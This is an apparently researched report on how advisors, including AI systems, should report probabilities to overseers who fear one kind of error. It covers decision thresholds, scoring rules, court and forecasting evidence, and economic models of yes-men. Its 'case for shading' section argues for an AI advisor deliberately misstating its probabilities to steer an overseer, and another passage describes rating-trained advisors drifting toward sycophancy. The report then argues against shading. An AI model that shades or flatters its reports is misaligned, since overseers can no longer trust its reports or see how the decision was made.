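# Communicating uncertainty to overseers whose incentives favor one kind of error

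## Two kinds of error and the overseer's incentive to act

Doctors, judges, flood officers and military commanders often have to decide whether to act on a danger before anyone can know if it is real. They first get an estimate from a colleague, a risk score, a weather model or, increasingly, an AI system that reports a probability and the evidence behind it. In this report, the *advisor* is the source of that estimate, and the *overseer* is the person who receives it and decides whether to act.

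The overseer can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is acting when the event is not real, as when a surgeon operates on a healthy patient. A *miss*, or false negative, is failing to act when the event is real. The two errors usually differ in how much harm they do and whom they harm. An overseer who would lose their job over a miss but would face no consequences for a false alarm has a reason to act on weak evidence. This puts the advisor in an awkward position, because the overseer will not welcome an honest "probably not".

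"Acting" can mean treating a patient, ordering a strike, detaining a defendant or releasing a product. Which error counts as the miss depends on how the event is defined. If the event is "this product is safe enough to sell", a false alarm means releasing a dangerous product and a miss means holding back a good one. If the event is "this product is dangerous" and the action is withdrawal, the labels swap.

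### From a probability to an action

Suppose the evidence gives the event a probability p. Acting is a mistake only if the event is not real, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_FA, where c_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Holding back is a mistake only if the event is real, so its expected cost is p × c_miss. The two are equal when

p* = c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

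This p* is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than holding back. It depends only on the *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, because p* = 1 / (1 + cost ratio). The threshold is 50% if the two errors cost the same and 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses and may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. Another version of the case leaves out the cost of unnecessary support. Without it there is no threshold to compare the probability with, so the correct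 response is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

In the formula, c_miss and c_FA are differences between the two actions, because even a correct decision can do some harm (a drug that saves a patient still has side effects). So c_miss is how much worse holding back is than acting when the event is real, and c_FA is how much worse acting is than holding back when the event is not real.

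Meteorologists and physicians arrived at the same rule. The meteorologists' version is the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, traces it to Ångström in 1922. Someone facing possible ice on the road can pay C for protection, or do nothing and lose L if the ice comes. A false alarm wastes C, and a miss costs L − C because the user saved the price of protection. Putting these amounts into the formula gives a threshold of C/L.

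In medicine, the idea comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as a rule that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. B is therefore the loss from a miss, and H is the loss from a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer also give two thresholds for when the doctor can order a test first. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

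The formula assumes that one can state the probability independently of how bad each error would be. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that treatment should prevent. With recurrent blood clots, for example, the clot enters the calculation twice, once as the disease and once as the harm. They also note that the thresholds doctors use in practice can look implausibly far from the calculated ones. So p* is a standard for judging a decision, given how bad each error would be, but a fairly poor description of how people decide.

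### Good estimates and good decisions

Two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things, because they weigh the errors differently. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make this point about emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* and add that no set of weights is correct for everyone. A crowded emergency department and an anxious parent may reasonably want different thresholds.

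However harmful each kind of error is, we can ask the advisor for probabilities that are good in two separate senses. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the advisor is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability turn out to be real. *Discrimination* is how well the advisor ranks real cases above the others, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns.

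An advisor can be calibrated but poor at ranking cases by risk, or the reverse. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) uses rainfall records from Devon in which the heaviest category occurred in about 5% of periods. A forecaster who announced "5%" every time would be roughly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to prepare. A forecaster who ranked the periods very well but halved every probability would preserve the ranking, but a user who acted only when the forecast reached 25% would be waiting for a probability that should have been given as 50%.

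The triage study shows why the distinction matters in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only about 48% of clear emergencies in a set of written cases and sent about 10% of the non-emergencies to hospital. Yamin and colleagues then asked several language models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, for the probability that each case was an emergency. All of them ranked the cases very well, with AUROC scores between 0.95 and 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency; guessing gives 0.5.) Much of the failure therefore looks like a threshold set too high rather than poor medical judgment. The threshold doesn't seem to explain all of it, because at the same false-alarm rate the service still caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities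 would have allowed. Nobody outside the company knows how the service was configured.

### Who pays for the error

It is often proper to treat one kind of error as much worse than the other. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. Taken literally, so that one false conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the maxim implies convicting only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. With food stamps, refusing a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than feeding one that does not, so the office should approve applications on fairly modest evidence. In both cases one error is worse for society as a whole, and an overseer who takes more care to avoid it is doing the job properly.

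The problem arises when errors have different consequences for the overseer than for the people the decision serves. Cofone and Strandburg list several ways this happens. An official's superiors may notice benefits paid in error but not benefits wrongly refused. The agency may pay for benefits from its own budget while the gains go to others. Or an official who fears complaints about refusals may approve too readily. To an outsider, the resulting pattern of errors can look just like a justified one. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat an unexplained asymmetry as grounds for demanding a justification, not as proof of self-interest.

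Economists model the conflict by giving each party its own table of losses. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, do this for a judge who must jail or release a defendant after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Unlike the algorithm's designer, the judge loses more from a mistake if it went against the recommendation. If that is right, advice both informs the overseer and changes what the overseer stands to lose.

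Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence for this in Kentucky's bail courts. The paper's model assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputations. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person is rearrested, the mistake is visible, but a mistaken detention stays hidden because a jailed defendant has no chance to show that release would have been fine. (Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, where a decision prevents the collection of the data that would have tested it.) Judges therefore have a private reason to lean toward detention.

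In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, and judges could already hear the risk level before the law changed. Yet lenient decisions in marginal cases rose by 30–40%, after an adjustment for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels. Little should have changed if recommendations worked only by informing people. Albright takes the rise as a sign that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging for judges, who could now point to the legislature. The results fit that account but don't quite establish it, because the law also made the state's preference clear and required judges to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words on the phone were enough.

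Elections provide a second hint. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra detention improved safety by little that could be measured.

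This also happens outside courts. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, meaning that they passed over the option they thought best for the organization to protect themselves. The average was 2.5, and 80% of the managers admitted to at least one. Managers may be reluctant to admit such decisions, so the true figures are probably higher.

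People can also hold back to protect themselves. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe officials who don't act because a decision might bring them personal losses. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, give a first estimate that opportunities missed because of defensive decisions cost one large organization the equivalent of 10.8% of its annual revenue.

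Weather warnings give a numerical example of the same pressure. Economou and colleagues drew up one loss table for a member of the public and another for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. A red warning before a nearly dry day costs the public 25 and the forecaster 70, while failing to warn of the heaviest rain costs either of them 100. The public's net loss from a missed warning is only 75, because a red warning would have cost them 25 anyway. If those are the only two kinds of weather and the only choice is between a red warning and none, a red warning is worthwhile for the public once the probability of the heaviest rain passes 25%, but for the forecaster only above about 41%. With the full tables and the same rain probabilities, the public's losses justify a red warning whenever the forecast is bad enough, while the forecaster's never do. The loss tables are invented for illustration,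 but the UK Met Office's automated first-guess tool behaved much more like the embarrassed forecaster, issuing only one red warning in the whole winter of 2013–14.

### A worked example

If an institution loses 1 from a false alarm and 3 from a miss, its threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The overseer it employs also loses 1 from a false alarm, in paperwork and annoyance, but loses 19 from a miss, because a miss leads to an inquiry that names the overseer. The overseer's own threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

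Suppose a calibrated advisor reports 10% for each of 100 cases, so about 10 are real and 90 are not. If the overseer acts on all of them, the 90 false alarms cause the institution and the overseer a loss of 90 each. If the overseer holds back on all of them, the 10 misses cause a loss of 30 for the institution and 190 for the overseer. The institution is therefore better off when the overseer holds back, but the overseer is better off acting.

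| Probability in each of 100 cases | Cost of acting, to either | Cost of holding, to the institution | Cost of holding, to the overseer | Institution's better choice | Overseer's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 6 | 38 | hold | hold |
| 10% | 90 | 30 | 190 | hold | act |
| 40% | 60 | 120 | 760 | act | act |

(The overseer's costs may be in lost promotions and the institution's in money, so there is no sense in comparing 190 with 30. What counts is each party's own comparison between acting and holding.)

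The overseer and the institution both prefer to hold back below 5% and to act above 25%, so they disagree only between those probabilities. Each time the overseer acts at a probability p in that band, the institution loses an expected (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, compared with holding back. That comes to 76 per 100 cases at 6% but only 4 at 24%, so the losses are largest where the advisor was fairly sure there was nothing there. An advisor with very good discrimination would reduce these losses by leaving fewer cases in the band, since most of its probabilities would be near 0 or 1.

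The example assumes that 1 to 3 is the right ratio for the people the institution serves, but it may not be. Institutions also have reputations to protect, and an overseer with a 5% threshold may sincerely believe that a miss is a catastrophe.

But suppose the ratio is right, and the advisor knows both thresholds and believes the probability is 10%. If it reports 10%, the overseer will act and the institution will be worse off. If it reports 4%, the overseer will hold back, as the institution needs, but the advisor will have misstated its belief. *Shading* is reporting a probability other than one's belief in order to change what the overseer does or thinks. Whether it is ever justified depends partly on decision theory and partly on what happens once overseers realize that advisors do it.

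Training may also teach the advisor to report something other than its honest estimate. Developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. An overseer who already wants to act may prefer a report of 30% to a report of 10%, because 30% is also above the institution's threshold and makes the action easy to defend afterwards. An advisor that learns from those ratings could drift toward *sycophancy*, shifting its reports toward the overseer's view more than that view justifies as evidence. Grading the advisor against what happened would pull it back toward its honest estimate, at least under a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's real belief. But acting can hide the outcome. When a judge detains someone, for example, nobody sees what that person would have done if released, so the overseer's opinion may be the only grade available.

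## Decision theory: one honest probability, or one adjusted for the overseer

The usual advice to forecasters is to report what they believe and leave the stakes to whoever decides. The advisor has studied the evidence, while the overseer (or the overseer's institution) has to settle how bad each error would be. Because a probability depends only on the evidence, the same number can serve clinics with thresholds of 9% and 40%, and it stays correct if a cheaper treatment changes the threshold.

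*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rational decision-maker who has the probability of each outcome given the evidence needs nothing else from that evidence to choose well, provided the decision-maker has no relevant information beyond what the model used. Doctors and judges often have additional information, such as a patient's manner or a defendant's remorse.

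### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and the report. For an advisor who believes the probability is q and reports r, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The advisor can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term is zero only when r = q. So an advisor who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10%, about 0.097 for reporting 1.7%, and 0.13 for reporting 30%.

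Some reasonable-looking grades don't have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same advisor would expect to lose 0.1 + 0.8r, so its best report would be 0%. Training on that grade would teach an advisor to round every belief to 0% or 100%.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that a user's losses also work as a proper scoring rule. Suppose the overseer acts whenever the advisor's reported probability is above the overseer's threshold, and the advisor is graded by the overseer's resulting loss. Misreporting can only switch the overseer from the better action to the worse one, so the advisor gains nothing by it.

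The proof requires that the same person's losses determine both the action and the grade. In the earlier worked example, with thresholds of 5% for the overseer and 25% for the institution, an honest report of 10% gives the institution an expected loss of 0.9, while a shaded report of 4% gives it only 0.3. An advisor would therefore learn to shade reports if graded on the institution's losses, but would learn to report honestly if graded with the Brier score.

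### Forecasting for users whose costs are unknown

A weather service or a maker of diagnostic software rarely knows how much each kind of error will harm its users. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a good Brier score does not guarantee protection for all of them. In their example, half of the events are real, and a forecaster says only "0%" or "100%" and is right four times in five. The average Brier penalty is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for saying "50%" every time. But suppose a user loses 1 from a false alarm and 9 from a miss. Over 100 events, trusting the confident forecaster leads to 10 misses and 10 false alarms, for a loss of 100. If the user hears "50%" every time, they always act, which leads to 50 false alarms and a loss of 50.

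The confident forecaster did the damage by saying "0%" about cases that were real 20% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would have said "20%", and the user would have acted. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this protection is general. If a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the user's regret is at most four times the forecaster's total calibration error. (*Regret* here is the extra loss compared with knowing only how common the event is, which is a low bar.)

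Users don't need perfect calibration. Tiny changes to each forecast can ruin the measured calibration without changing anyone's decision. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose U-calibration error, the largest regret that any user with bounded payoffs could suffer. The largest regret among users who choose between two actions at a single threshold, as the overseer does here, is at least half the U-calibration error.

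*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard. Developers normally train a model for one set of costs, and its output may not be useful for another. Suppose the probability of a disease is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. The slope of the line that separates patients worth treating from the rest depends on the cost ratio, so a model trained to draw only one of those lines lacks the information needed to draw the others. An *omnipredictor* is a single model that avoids this problem. Each user applies their own costs to its output, roughly as if the output were the true probability, and does almost as well as they would with the best rule for those costs in a chosen class.

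To get this guarantee, Gopalan and colleagues require *multicalibration*, which is calibration within each of many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. They also require losses that are convex and don't change too abruptly, and a learning method that can at least beat guessing whenever some rule in the class does fairly well. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) restates a later theorem that replaces multicalibration with weaker conditions and allows non-convex losses. The guarantee can still require a lot of data. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the data needed by one 2023 method grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for minimizing a single known loss. Halving the error would then take about 1,000 times as much data instead of four times.

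Full calibration over many possible outcomes, such as a long list of skin diseases, needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement, *decision calibration*, which covers only users who choose among a limited number of actions. Such a user cannot do better, on average, by following the decision rule of someone who weighs errors differently. The user can also work out their average loss from the forecasts alone, which is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients. Neither guarantee applies to any individual patient, and both assume that the user decides from the forecast alone.

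These results strongly support reporting one honest number when users' losses from errors differ for legitimate reasons. They don't help with a self-serving overseer, because they all measure success by the user's own losses. If the overseer's 5% threshold comes from fear of an inquiry, a forecast that is good for every user is good for that overseer too.

### The case for shading

Honest advice can even leave the institution worse off than no advice. As in the worked example, a false alarm is a loss of 1 for both the institution and the overseer, and a miss is a loss of 3 for the institution and 19 for the overseer. If 4 of 100 cases are real and there is no advice, every case has a 4% probability, so the overseer doesn't act and the institution loses 12 from the 4 misses. A calibrated advisor sorts the cases into 40 with a 10% probability and 60 with a 0% probability. The overseer acts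 on the 40 and has 36 false alarms, which raises the institution's loss to 36 and lowers the overseer's from 76 to 36.

The advisor could prevent this by shading, which is easiest to see in odds, the probability that the event is real divided by the probability that it isn't. The overseer's 5% threshold is odds of 1/19, and the institution's 25% threshold is odds of 1/3, which is 19/3 times as high. If the advisor divides the odds of every belief by 19/3, a belief of 25% becomes a report of 5%, and the overseer acts exactly when the institution would want. A belief of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 1/57, so the advisor reports about 1.7%.

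| Advisor's belief | Shaded report | Institution's better choice | Overseer with a 5% threshold | Second reader with a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | hold | holds | holds |
| 30% | 6.3% | act | acts | holds |
| 60% | 19% | act | acts | holds |
| 80% | 39% | act | acts | acts |

There are good reasons to shade the reports. Shaded reports keep every case in the right order and lead the overseer to the decisions the institution would have made. Nobody has to persuade the overseer to care less about an inquiry, or wait years for the institution to reform how it assigns blame. The people who suffer from false alarms, such as a defendant in jail or a healthy patient in surgery, have no say in the overseer's threshold. And an advisor who knows that an honest 10% will lead to a needless operation can't easily disclaim all responsibility for it.

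*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a related problem, in which someone designs forecasts for a decision-maker with different interests and may use only a small amount of calibration error. If the designer cares which action follows but not whether the event is real, the designer's best forecasts are overconfident when the true expected outcome is high, underconfident when it is low and calibrated in between. This describes a salesperson better than the institution here, whose losses depend on whether the event is real. The result is therefore evidence that a little distortion can benefit the designer, but it doesn't show how to protect the public.

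### How shading fails

An overseer who keeps records will notice that a quarter of the cases reported at 5% turn out to be real. The overseer can then multiply the reported odds by 19/3, read 1.7% as 10%, and act as before. If the advisor responds by dividing the odds by 19/3 a second time, it has to report the same 10% case at about 0.3%. An overseer who has learned to inflate every report will also read another advisor's honest 10% as 41%.

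The last column of the table shows what happens when the report reaches a second reader, who may be a colleague on the next shift or a court reviewing the decision. This reader has the proper threshold of 25% but doesn't know the probability was shaded, and so holds back on a case the advisor thinks is 60% likely to be real. The expected loss from holding back is 1.8 on the institution's scale, against 0.4 for acting. The second reader wrongly holds back on every case the advisor puts between 25% and about 68%. The same thing happens if the advisor has misjudged the overseer and the overseer's threshold was already 25%.

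Shading also hides who made the decision. Dividing the odds by 19/3 has the same effect as inventing a test result that counts against the event. The advisor has in effect set the threshold for acting, but the record shows only a low probability, so readers can't see or dispute how false alarms were weighed against misses. The advisor could instead report 10% and add that the institution's policy is to act only above 25%. This keeps the evidence separate from the weighing of errors, and it still works when everyone knows about it. It may not change what a frightened overseer does, so false alarms may continue until the institution changes the overseer's incentives. This is a real drawback of honest reporting, but shading avoids it only until someone finds out.

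### Tests of deliberately miscalibrated AI

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people deliberately miscalibrated probabilities. They used four tasks for lay people: dating paintings, recognizing American cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice and could then change their answer. The original "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group and was roughly calibrated. From several thousand answers, the researchers modeled how people respond to advice (they ignored it about half the time) and used the model to find the distortion that should make final answers most accurate. That distortion made the advice more confident.

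They then gave new participants in the United States either the original or the overconfident advice, with 50 people per task. Accuracy was higher with the overconfident advice on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it was higher by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. This is probably because people were making too little use of advice that was better than their own judgment. On their own, people in the first group were right 64–73% of the time, while the advice was right 78–90% of the time. The gains were larger where the advice was better.

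*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), by contrast, reports experiments in which an overconfident AI led people to rely on advice they should have rejected, and their accuracy improved less than with a calibrated AI. An underconfident AI led people to ignore advice they should have used.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports a preregistered experiment from November 2026 that used an AI to teach 300 novices to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They first practiced with the true answers, then with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated versions, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

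Calibration error (0 is perfect) fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. But this group improved no more than the others at telling the cells apart. Its participants seem to have learned to be less certain in general without learning which cells deserved more doubt. The researchers say that the result doesn't justify covert misreporting, and that the calibrated probability should stay available alongside any version adjusted for teaching.

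These experiments didn't test shading for a biased overseer. Vodrahalli and colleagues pushed probabilities away from 50%, and the cautious display in the 2026 experiment kept them closer to 50%, whereas shading moves every probability in the same direction. The participants also had no private reason to prefer one kind of error. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted to treat one kind of error as worse than the other, but they didn't try it. They also didn't study experts or people who get to know the advisor over time, and they say that their AI can mislead users and that the method isn't ready for practical use. The experiments do support paying attention to how people read probabilities, since an accurate number can still leave its reader with the wrong degree of confidence.

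### Calibration that allows for what the overseer knows

An overseer with information of their own can have trouble even with a perfectly calibrated advisor. Imagine a doctor whose suspicion about each patient is either low or high, and an AI that reports either 40% or 60%, with equal numbers of patients in each combination. The true frequencies of disease (invented for this example) are these:

| | AI reports 40% | AI reports 60% |
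|---|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion is low | 10% | 70% |
| Doctor's suspicion is high | 70% | 50% |

The AI is calibrated, because the average disease rate in each column equals the probability the AI reports. The doctor's suspicion is informative too, since disease is more common in the bottom row. But if treatment is worthwhile above 60%, a doctor who strongly suspects disease should treat when the AI reports 40% and not when it reports 60%, a rule no sensible doctor would think of.

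*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that such cases exist for a broad class of costs. The paper calls an advisor's confidence *aligned* if the event never becomes less frequent when the advisor's confidence, the human's confidence or both go up. With perfect alignment, a person who trusts higher numbers more can reach the best possible decisions. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the advisor separately for each level of the human's confidence. In the example, the AI would report 10% or 70% when the doctor's suspicion is low, and 70% or 50% when it is high.

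This changes the report according to the overseer's view, but each number is still an honest probability, now based on the doctor's suspicion as well as the scan, so it isn't shading. It isn't sycophancy either, provided the adjustment comes from what happened to patients. If a frightened doctor reports high suspicion about everyone, that suspicion will do little to predict the outcomes, and the AI will give it little weight. This safeguard is missing where acting hides the outcome.

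To check the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The Cities task had the best alignment and was the only one in which people with AI advice ranked cases better than the AI alone. The researchers urge caution, and the four tasks can differ in many ways besides alignment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that controlled alignment directly. Its 703 participants guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's probability and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for three groups of about 100 people, but the 21 cards were selected to make people's impressions more or less aligned with its probability.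 When their first guess was poor, people in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. That difference probably overstates the benefit of alignment, because the groups also saw differently biased samples of cards.

A fourth group better shows what an advisor could achieve by changing its reports. This group saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities using data from 302 other participants. The improvement was only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was weak when the first guess had been poor (an evidence ratio of 2.59) and strong when it had been good (over 100). So the method seems to help a little in a simple game where both errors are equally bad, but nobody in these studies was under pressure to act.

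### When advice changes what the overseer investigates

Before deciding whether to act, overseers can often order a test, reread the file or ask a colleague, and the advice they receive affects whether they do. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a rational decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much further to investigate. They judge the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of investigating, because the decision-maker often bears that cost alone and unobserved.

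In one example, a patient has a 30% chance of being in a mild state, a 60% chance of being in a state where treatment is harmful and a 10% chance of being in a severe state. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 in those states, and no treatment is worth 0. Without advice, the doctor investigates, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3, or 0.30 per patient on average. For everyone else, treatment looks harmful on average and further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. Some patients in the mild state miss a treatment that would have helped them, and the average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%. The doctor is still better off after subtracting the effort of investigating, with a net value of 0.30 instead of 0.12.

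Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice does this kind of harm, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They suggest that institutions using AI advice should track follow-up tests and record reviews as well as final decisions.

They also prove that, for a broad family of investigation costs, the harm cannot occur when there are only two possible states, such as a threat being real or not. But the theorem values decisions by the decision-maker's own payoffs, so it doesn't rule out harm to an institution whose overseer has different costs, as the example with 36 false alarms showed. It also doesn't cover shaded advice, because it assumes that the decision-maker interprets the advice correctly. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the probability is between 3% and 40% would order one if told an honest 10%, but not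 if told a shaded 1.7%.

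## Economic models of advisors rewarded for agreement

An advisor may deliberately shade a report to protect the institution. But rewards for agreement can be enough to make an advisor drift toward the overseer's *leaning* (the conclusion or action the overseer favors before hearing any advice) without meaning to mislead anyone. Economists have modeled this kind of advice since the early 1980s, mostly with employees, consultants and newspapers in mind. The models differ mainly in what the advisor wants and how much the overseer can check.

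### Advice that nobody can check

Much of this work builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a model of what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. The advisor knows the true state of the world, the overseer chooses an action, and they disagree slightly about which action is best. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when each side is responding as well as it can to the other, the advisor reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repairs errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

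Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, work through a simple case. The state ω is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For example, ω could be the severity of a coming storm, and the overseer chooses an alert level a. The overseer's loss is (a − ω)², so the best alert level for the overseer is ω. The advisor's loss is (a − ω − b)², so the advisor prefers an alert level that is higher by b.

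Honest reporting of exact numbers isn't stable in this setting. If the overseer believed every number, the advisor would add its bias, b, to each one. The overseer would learn to subtract b, which would give the advisor a reason to add more. A vague report can stay credible because the advisor can exaggerate only by naming a higher interval, which would raise the alert further than even the advisor wants.

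To find the intervals, consider a storm exactly on the boundary t between two of them. The advisor must be indifferent between the two alerts that could follow, so the advisor's ideal alert, t + b, lies halfway between them. The overseer sets each alert at the midpoint of its interval. Together these conditions make each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lowest has length

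ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

and N can only be as large as keeps this length above zero. A disagreement of 0.04 allows four intervals, and a disagreement of 0.12 allows two.

| | b = 0.04 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0–0.01, 0.01–0.18, 0.18–0.51, 0.51–1 | 0–0.26, 0.26–1 |
| Overseer's alert levels | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.13, 0.63 |
| Overseer's average loss | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Advisor's average loss | 0.015 | 0.050 |
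| Advisor's average loss if honest and believed | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The overseer's loss would be zero if the advisor were fully honest and 0.083 if there were no advice. A disagreement of b = 0.12 therefore removes about 42% of the advice's potential value. The advisor is also worse off, and would willingly make a binding promise to be honest if it could. Once b reaches 0.25, the advisor can't send any useful message. These results are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores the advisor.

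In the model, only the gap between the two parties' preferences matters, not whose motives are better. An advisor who serves the institution and faces an overseer afraid of an inquiry is in much the same position as a salesperson facing a careful buyer. This adds to the case against shading advice, since the advice becomes vague however good the advisor's reasons are. But the model doesn't explain why anyone would shift toward the overseer's preference, because its advisor is promoting their own.

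### Pay for matching the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies employees whose firm judges their work subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number and already has a rough estimate. The employee can work to get a better estimate, but nobody will ever learn the right answer, so the boss pays more the closer the employee's estimate is to the boss's own.

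Careful, honest work earns the most under this scheme if the boss's errors are random and the employee knows nothing about the boss's figure, because the employee's best guess at that figure is then also the best guess at the truth. A hint about the boss's figure changes the incentive. An employee who thinks a threat has a 10% chance of being real, but has learned that the boss's figure is 60%, earns the most by reporting 60%. The boss then gets back their own opinion, and the employee puts effort into working out what the boss thinks instead of studying the evidence.

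Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, however, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that a firm can get both effort and honesty with an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract. If they are right, the problem comes from how the firm pays employees rather than from subjective judgment itself.

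According to the Overcoming Bias post, a boss in this model should hide their own estimate until the last possible moment, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. One explanation it offers is that bosses have their own bosses, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. An overseer who expects an inquiry has a similar reason to want the advisor's agreement on record.

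### A reputation for accuracy

An overseer who wants only the truth can still push an advisor toward agreement. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a newspaper whose readers can't observe its quality directly and must judge it by its reports. Poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones, so a reader who firmly believes a claim will reasonably think less of a source that denies it.

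Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that a threat is real. Half of all advisors are excellent and always right, and the rest are ordinary and right 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Gentzkow and Shapiro's. An excellent advisor reports "real" 70% of the time, and an honest ordinary advisor does so 62% of the time. So hearing "real" raises the overseer's estimate of the chance that the advisor is excellent from 50% to 53%, while hearing "not real" lowers it to 44%.

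An ordinary advisor who cares about reputation now has a reason to report some "not real" findings as "real". If the overseer never learns the truth, ordinary advisors do this until they report "real" exactly as often as excellent ones. In this example, that means changing 21% of their "not real" findings. Of 100 cases, 30 are harmless, and an honest ordinary advisor would correctly clear 24 of them. An ordinary advisor protecting a reputation clears only 19. That advisor also catches three more real threats, though not through better evidence, but total errors rise from 20 to 22.

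Nobody in this model values agreement for its own sake, and the bias toward agreement can leave everyone worse off. The bias grows as the overseer's prior belief gets stronger and shrinks as ordinary advisors become more accurate.

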